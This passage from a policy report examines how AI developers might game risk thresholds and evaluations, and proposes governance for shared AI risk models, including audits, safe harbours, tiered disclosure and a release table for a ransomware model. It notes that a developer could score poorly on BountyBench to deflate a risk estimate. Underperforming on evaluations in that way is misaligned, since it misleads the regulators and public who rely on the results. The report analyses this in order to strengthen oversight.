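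OpenAI's framework provides the clearest documented case of a changed threshold. An early version, from 2023, suggested that a system could count as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out important hacking tasks. A later version dropped the figure, and the Berkeley researchers could not find out why. OpenAI may have wanted more freedom, or it may have decided that productivity was a poor measure of danger, so calling the change gaming is conjecture.

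Some assessments also appear to be missing. At the time of the Berkeley paper, six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published the safety frameworks they had promised. The paper adds that tests often underestimate what determined attackers could do with a system, especially if they combine it with other tools. These underestimates could result from gaming, but limited time and money would have the same effect.

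None of this shows that a developer has deliberately chosen a weak test, setting or date to stay below a threshold. The concern is still reasonable, because such a choice would benefit the developer and would be hard to detect for a reader who saw only a summary.

SB 53 makes it harder for developers to leave a change like OpenAI's unexplained. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though the law doesn't require the justification to be a good one. The Berkeley paper says SB 53 makes developers specify "measurable" thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards, but the law only requires them to describe how they define and assess their thresholds. The EU Code does require thresholds to be measurable.

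The Code also requires at least one risk tier that the system has not reached, so when a system reaches the highest tier, the developer has to add another above it. This is sensible, because there should always be a further warning level, but it means that a system described as "below the highest tier" can be more dangerous each year.

The American laws may encourage vague wording, because both let the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A breach is easier to show if the developer promised to stop at a 2 per cent risk than if it promised to respond to "significant" risk, since it can nearly always argue that it kept the vaguer promise.

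### How well the defences work

Using several indicators makes an assessment harder to game, provided that the developer can't choose among them afterwards. Suppose a dangerous system has a 30 per cent chance of a reassuring result on any one test. A developer that runs five independent tests and publishes only the best result has an 83 per cent chance of getting a reassuring one. If the system needs a reassuring result on all five, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent. The stricter rule would also fail some safe systems. One with a 90 per cent chance of a reassuring result on each test would fail at least one test 41 per cent of the time. The results are also unlikely to be independent, since a developer that gives its system poor tools will lower its scores on all five tests at once.

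Keeping test questions secret stops a developer from training its system on the answers, at least at first. But outside testers often have to run their questions on the developer's own computers, where the developer could record them. Under the Code, developers promise not to train on outside tests without permission. However, the Code also allows testers to work on the developer's premises or on hardware the developer supplies, where it could still record the questions. Secrecy also prevents independent researchers from spotting bad questions.

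Outside testers can choose their own settings, which helps against weak testing more than secret questions do. The Code says that developers should give an adequate number of these testers free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. The testers must not depend financially on the developer, and the developer normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. The developer sets the criteria for choosing testers and must publish those criteria. SB 53 is much weaker because it requires a developer to disclose how far outsiders were involved but not to involve any.

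Both American laws ban all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only large developers can be fined. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that New York's original limits were ten times as high. The smallest company that can be fined has $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine would be 0.2 per cent of that, and delaying a release could easily cost the company more.

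The ban also exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This rightly protects honest mistakes, but it could also protect a developer that chose a generous setting and had a plausible reason for it. A prosecutor would probably need evidence that the developer had seen a worse result and hidden it.

Employees are the people most likely to have that evidence. An employee may know, for example, that the company ran five tests and published one, which no outsider could work out from the published summary. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who work on critical safety risks for telling California's Attorney General or federal authorities about a violation or a serious danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee each month what they have done about the report. The New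 York State Senate's text has no equivalent section.

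## Proposals for governing a shared AI risk model

AI developers control most of the tests and thresholds in their own risk assessments, so some researchers want risk models that outsiders can check and correct. A September 2026 workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues discusses who should build these models, audit them and see their details. It draws on the views of 22 experts and is meant to clarify questions more than to answer them, so its proposals are only outlines.

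### Several models and a record of assumptions

The participants expected to need several risk models, partly because different decisions require different models. A regulator deciding whether an AI system is too dangerous to release needs a cautious estimate of the total risk. A bank choosing between staff training and better email filters only needs to know which would prevent more losses. SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks leave out many kinds of attack, so they would probably give the regulator too low a total, but they could still help the bank.

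Comparing models also shows which assumptions matter. Suppose one model estimates yearly losses at $100 million and another at $400 million, mainly because the second includes new gangs attracted by high profits. Researchers would then know to study whether high profits do attract new gangs. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining estimates as weather forecasters do, giving more weight to models that predict better. In this example, equal weights would give $250 million, while giving the first model three times the weight of the second would give $175 million. Weather forecasters can calculate such weights because they soon learn whether their forecasts were right. AI risk modellers have no comparable record, so for now their weights would be based mostly on opinion.

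Perhaps the most practical proposal is to record the assumptions behind every parameter, the evidence for them, and the modellers' confidence in them. SaferAI's ransomware model, for example, assumes that each gang makes about 200 attempts a year. If the police seized a gang's files, the maintainers could search the record for every estimate that the files might contradict. Some of the best evidence would come from logs of how criminals use AI services, but AI developers hold those logs and would have to agree to share them.

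The participants did not agree on how often to update a model, but they generally thought that new evidence, as well as a fixed schedule, should trigger updates. The trigger might be a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, or a test result that contradicts a central assumption. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends regular updates, partly because AI can shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

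SaferAI's human experts took eight weeks to estimate one scenario, so they could not keep up with monthly updates. Someone also has to decide whether a new AI system is capable enough to trigger an update, and a maintainer short of money has a reason to decide that it isn't. A compulsory yearly review would at least limit how long an outdated estimate stays in use.

### Separating builders from auditors

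The workshop participants thought that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. Some wanted developers to produce at least the baseline models, which outside evaluators would then test, challenge and extend with their own information. The companies that create the risk would then bear much of the cost, but they would also choose the starting assumptions. Reviewers may find it easier to adjust a number in the model than to ask whether the model should use a different quantity.

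An external audit is not necessarily independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what to examine, and could sometimes block the publication of bad results. The remedies they list include pooled funding, a legal right to publish critical findings, and a regulator's list of auditors who rotate between companies. Jackson and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors at random. Rotation and random assignment both require many qualified auditors. If only six organisations could do the work and four had recently advised the developer, only two would be left for the random draw.

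Auditors have some standards to build on. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard has the broadest audit scope proposed so far. At its higher levels, auditors get deep access to a developer's systems and safety processes for months. The paper also notes that established guidance on managing the risks of models, revised in 2026, excludes generative AI because it is changing so quickly. The guidance could still apply to the calculation in SaferAI's models, which is ordinary statistics. But the simulated experts that supplied many of the numbers are generative AI, so an auditor would have to work out how to check them.

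An auditor could also test a model one part at a time. If the model predicts that AI doubles a novice's chance of breaking into a computer, a randomised trial can check that prediction, even though nobody can check the model's estimate of total damage. The auditor should compare the prediction with the trial's results before the modellers add those results to the model, because agreement afterwards would prove little.

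### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal or other penalties if they meet certain conditions. The workshop participants wanted one for developers, evaluators and government bodies that disclose a risk before anyone has a remedy. For example, a developer might discover that its AI system makes one stage of a ransomware attack much easier. A warning would help companies prepare, but the developer has a reason not to give one, because it would give future victims evidence that the developer had known about the danger.

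Ziosi and colleagues discuss a related proposal to protect good-faith outside evaluators from being sued or losing their accounts. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but it does not help an outside researcher whose account a developer has closed.

If a safe harbour is too broad, a company could mention a danger in an appendix, do nothing about it, and then claim protection when somebody gets hurt. A narrower rule could protect disclosure but leave the company liable for failing to take reasonable precautions afterwards. Evaluators would need different conditions, such as having to give the developer time to respond before publishing. The workshop did not work out these conditions, and Ziosi and colleagues consider enforcement unresolved.

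### Tiered disclosure and SaferAI's pledge

Under the workshop's version of tiered disclosure, the public would get the broad findings, while trusted technical bodies would also get detailed scenarios, parameters and parts of the model's structure. Each body's access would depend on its legal mandate or security clearance. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed similar tiers for biological tests.

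The workshop paper favours restricting detailed parameters, but SaferAI plans to release them. In its post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI says that it is publishing all its work openly and will release all nine fully estimated models. Three of the workshop paper's eleven authors, Malcolm Murray, Jakub Kryś and Henry Papadatos, also co-wrote the report that presents those models.

The two positions are closer than they seem. The workshop paper reports participants' views on chemical, biological and nuclear threats as well as cybercrime, and someone can consistently want to publish a ransomware gang's success rate but withhold the success rate of each step in making a pathogen. But SaferAI says it is now applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and its post makes no exception for them. It will have to decide whether "all our work" includes those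 parameters. If in doubt, it could restrict access at first and publish later, since publication can't be undone.

### Who gains from publication

Disagreements of this kind are often about whether information is more useful to attackers or defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide this. The paper followed OpenAI's decision to delay the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from software security, where publishing a flaw usually helps people fix it.

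Shevlane and Dafoe think this comparison often fails. In one of their examples, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no software update can change. Locks can be just as hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system.

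How much publication helps attackers depends first on whether they would get the information anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other criminals. The second factor is whether they can use it, which depends on whether they read such publications, how much else they would need, and how easily they can turn advice for defenders into a plan of attack. Attackers with intermediate skills gain the most, because a top hacker already knows the information and a complete beginner cannot apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this intermediate range the "Goldilocks zone".

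Defenders may also know the information already. If they don't, its value to them depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how much it costs to put in place everywhere. A website's owner can fix a flaw for all its users at once, but if 50,000 small companies share a weakness, each one has to decide separately to fix it.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, sometimes made by researchers, that they may as well publish because someone else will soon publish the same thing. Everyone in a field could use that excuse. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

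### A release table for the ransomware model

The table applies these factors to five parts of SaferAI's ransomware model. It is only an illustration, and neither SaferAI nor the workshop has adopted it.

| Part | Do attackers already know it? | Could they use it? | Could defenders act on it? | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Yes, from public catalogues | Hardly | Yes, by spotting missing steps | Publish |
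| Baseline parameters | Gangs know their own figures | A little, to estimate profits | Yes, by correcting them and comparing threats | Publish with sources and ranges |
| Uplift estimates | Partly | Yes, if they have not yet tried AI | Yes, but it may take months | Publish, but warn defenders first about anything new |
| Bottleneck ranking | Experienced gangs do | Less experienced gangs might | Yes, if it fits their own network | Publish for typical companies, not named ones |
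| Code | The methods are standard | Only to analyse other attacks | Yes, by finding bugs | Publish without data on sensitive scenarios |

The baseline parameters are the least obvious case. They imply that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or roughly $210,000 for each of ten members. That figure might encourage a programmer who is considering crime, but news reports of multimillion-dollar ransoms are probably more encouraging, and the model's figure leaves out costs and the chance of prison.

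The uplift estimates and the bottleneck ranking matter most to moderately skilled gangs. Such a gang may keep failing without knowing whether its problem is typical, and it could use the ranking to decide which specialist to recruit. Defenders should gain more if they read the findings. A company with 100 employees probably won't, so the benefit depends on security firms building the findings into products that small companies already use.

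The answers would be different for SaferAI's models of attacks on electricity utilities, because outsiders would learn more from a ranking of weak points and utilities may need years to replace old equipment. It would make sense to give the ranking to utilities and security agencies first, and to publish only the models' structure and totals.

Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the non-security benefits of publication, such as scientific progress. The table also omits gaming by AI developers. SaferAI found that its ransomware estimate depends much more on the BountyBench score than on the Cybench score, so a developer that wanted a lower risk estimate would know to do badly on BountyBench. Hiding the uplift estimates would be a poor solution, because they are the part of the model that most needs criticism. Having an independent organisation run the tests would address the problem more directly.

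### One number from proposal to release

Applying the workshop's proposals to a single number makes them easier to judge. SaferAI assumed that 40 per cent of the relevant ransomware gangs both steal and encrypt data, although another source found data theft in 83 per cent of ransomware cases. This example uses the model's real figures with invented people and decisions.

An analyst proposes raising the parameter from 40 to 83 per cent. She submits the source, explains how it collected its cases, and names the version of the model she wants to change. She also declares that her employer sells software for detecting data theft. The editors can still consider her proposal, but because a higher figure would help sell that software, they should choose reviewers with no connection to her employer. The reviewers also should not have helped build the model.

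The first reviewer goes through the cases and finds that the criminals encrypted nothing in a quarter of the thefts, which leaves 62 per cent of cases with both theft and encryption. The second reviewer would keep the figure at 40 per cent. She objects that the source counts attacks, whereas the model's figure should be a share of gangs. If four in ten gangs used both methods and attacked twice as often as the others, they would account for 57 per cent of the attacks.

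The editors then test how much the disagreement matters:

| Share of gangs that steal and encrypt | Gangs | Yearly damage without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (current) | 10 | $102 million |
| 62% (first reviewer) | 15 | $158 million |
| 83% (proposed) | 21 | $212 million |

The choice could double the total but would not affect the bottleneck ranking, which does not depend on the number of gangs. SaferAI's comparison with real ransom payments cannot settle the question, because it scales up an average gang's income to cover every ransomware affiliate in the world, so the number of gangs in the scenario cancels out.

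The test also reveals a problem that neither reviewer noticed. The model has 12 gangs using the AI of late 2025, a figure that the estimators gave when the baseline was 10. If the editors raise the baseline to 15 and change nothing else, AI will appear to reduce the number of gangs by three. They have to obtain new estimates of the number of gangs using AI or, as a stopgap, raise the 12 in proportion, to 18. A more thorough test would vary several parameters together, since a gang that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. The work grows quickly as parameters are added, because five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

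The editors adopt 62 per cent as the best guess, with a range from 40 to 83. They publish the second reviewer's objection beside the number so that readers who agree with her can restore the 40 per cent figure. They release the revised model as version 1.1, with a note giving the old and new totals, the evidence, the analyst's interest and the reasons for the decision. They keep version 1.0 available because others may have cited it.

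Anyone with new evidence can appeal a decision, and someone who took no part in it handles the appeal. If an error looks serious, the editors can mark the number as disputed while they investigate. They should also count how many proposals would raise the estimated risk and how many would lower it. If nearly all would lower it, the review has probably become the kind of one-way ratchet that Barr predicted for bank stress tests, and the editors will have to look for errors that understate the risk themselves.

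### Four institutions to copy

The workshop participants liked the idea of an organisation similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which compares many independently developed models and summarises their results. This would suit a field with several competing risk models. But the IPCC works by consensus, which exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. According to Jackson and colleagues, its reports have understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of the models' projections. AI companies and their governments would have similar reasons to prefer reassuring figures. Publishing dissent, as in the ransomware example, would help, because readers could see a reviewer's higher estimate even if the summary was cautious. A smaller panel would be quicker and harder to lobby, but companies might trust it less and share less with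 it.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects confidential reports of safety problems. Jackson and colleagues describe it as a response to companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. An AI version could gather evidence that developers would not publish, such as a near miss during testing. But outsiders can't easily check a confidential report, and voluntary reports don't show how often something happens. Anonymity would also be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. A report with the airline's name removed could have come from many airlines, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, so an unusual technical detail could identify one of them.

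Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) let companies in an industry warn one another quickly about threats. The participants wanted one for AI. Its quick warnings would be useful for triggering updates to a risk model. However, members might keep the best information to themselves, and a small company outside the group could be exposed to an attack that every member knew about.

Some companies have proposed a system close to a mixture of these two. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would confidentially collect AI incidents and near misses, inform those affected and publish recommendations. NVIDIA, Cisco and CrowdStrike are among the companies helping to draft it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* recommends that no single vendor or part of the industry should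 control the findings. That rule is sensible, but companies with a common interest in playing down a problem could still do so together.

The Oasis Loss Modelling Framework is the closest of these precedents to a shared risk model. It is software for running catastrophe models, which estimate the damage from disasters such as hurricanes. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that 21 insurers, reinsurers and brokers owned it when it launched as a not-for-profit project. By July 2018 anyone could download all of it for free, according to Insurance Journal's *Oasis Loss Modelling Framework Offered Open Source, Free of Charge* (2018).

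The open software can also run models that are not open. ProgramBusiness' *Oasis Launches Independent Catastrophe Modelling Initiative* explains that members can run their own models, invite others to run them, or develop models for sale or licence. An AI equivalent could run a public ransomware model and a restricted biological one in the same program, letting users compare results without seeing the restricted parameters. This arrangement would have suited both SaferAI and the more cautious workshop participants.

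The weakness of Oasis is that running a closed model on open software does not make the model trustworthy. If a hurricane model underestimates how many roofs will blow off, the software will calculate the wrong loss. *Insurers play down ‘misuse’ threat of open source cat model framework* reports that, when Oasis launched, an established modelling firm warned that it could be "open to misuse". Misuse in this field presumably means relying on a bad model, since a hurricane model cannot help anyone cause a hurricane. The firm also had a commercial reason to discourage a free competitor, but anyone who opens a platform to all modellers must decide how to warn users about poor models.

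Insurers also have a better reason to want accurate estimates than AI developers do. An insurer that underestimates hurricane damage charges too little and loses money, whereas a developer whose risk is underestimated may be able to release its product sooner. A shared AI risk model owned only by developers would therefore lack one of Oasis's main safeguards. Insurers that sell cover against cyberattacks would be useful co-owners, because they lose money when the estimates are too low.

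### Who pays, who is liable and who can remove an entry

Oasis began with €2.8 million of public money from Climate-KIC, a European climate innovation programme. It later relied on its users for funding, with insurers, brokers and others committing more than $2 million over two years, as reported in Intelligent Insurer's *International re/insurers invest $2m in Oasis Loss Modelling Framework*.

The expert estimates for an AI risk model might cost less than that. At SaferAI's price of $10,000 per scenario, estimating all nine scenarios every three months would cost $360,000 a year, plus staff and software. It is harder to find funding that does not give the funder influence. If one developer paid half the budget, the editors would hesitate to publish an estimate that the developer disliked. Relying on a single government contract risks a sudden loss of funding, as nearly happened to the CVE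 programme. A compulsory fee from all large developers, paid into a common fund that they did not manage, would mostly avoid both problems, but it would require a law.

Liability is the least developed part of the proposals. Someone might sue the publisher because a criminal used the model, a company relied on a wrong estimate, or an entry unfairly described a named product as dangerous. A safe harbour could reasonably cover honest mistakes in all three cases, as long as the publisher had followed its own review procedure and corrected errors promptly. It should not cover a contributor who knowingly submitted false evidence. Disclaimers have limited effect. For example, Murray and colleagues' warning about their exact numbers would make little difference if a regulator wrote those numbers into a rule.

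People will want entries removed for different reasons, so the power to remove them needs limits. If an entry is wrong, the editors can reject it but keep its number and an explanation on the list, as the CVE programme does. If an entry is dangerous, they may have to hide its content at once. A small panel could make that decision, publish a notice that it had removed something, and review the removal after a fixed period. An AI developer should be able to request, but not order, the removal of an entry about its own product.

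Withdrawing published information works only if few people have copies. After the EPA took its chemical plant website offline, the same information remained in a public archive. A publisher that gives everyone the right to copy a risk model therefore gives up most of its power to withdraw it. Letting people read the model only in a reading room, as with the chemical plant estimates, would preserve that power, but it would also prevent checks that need a computer, such as rerunning the ransomware model with 62 per cent in place of 40.
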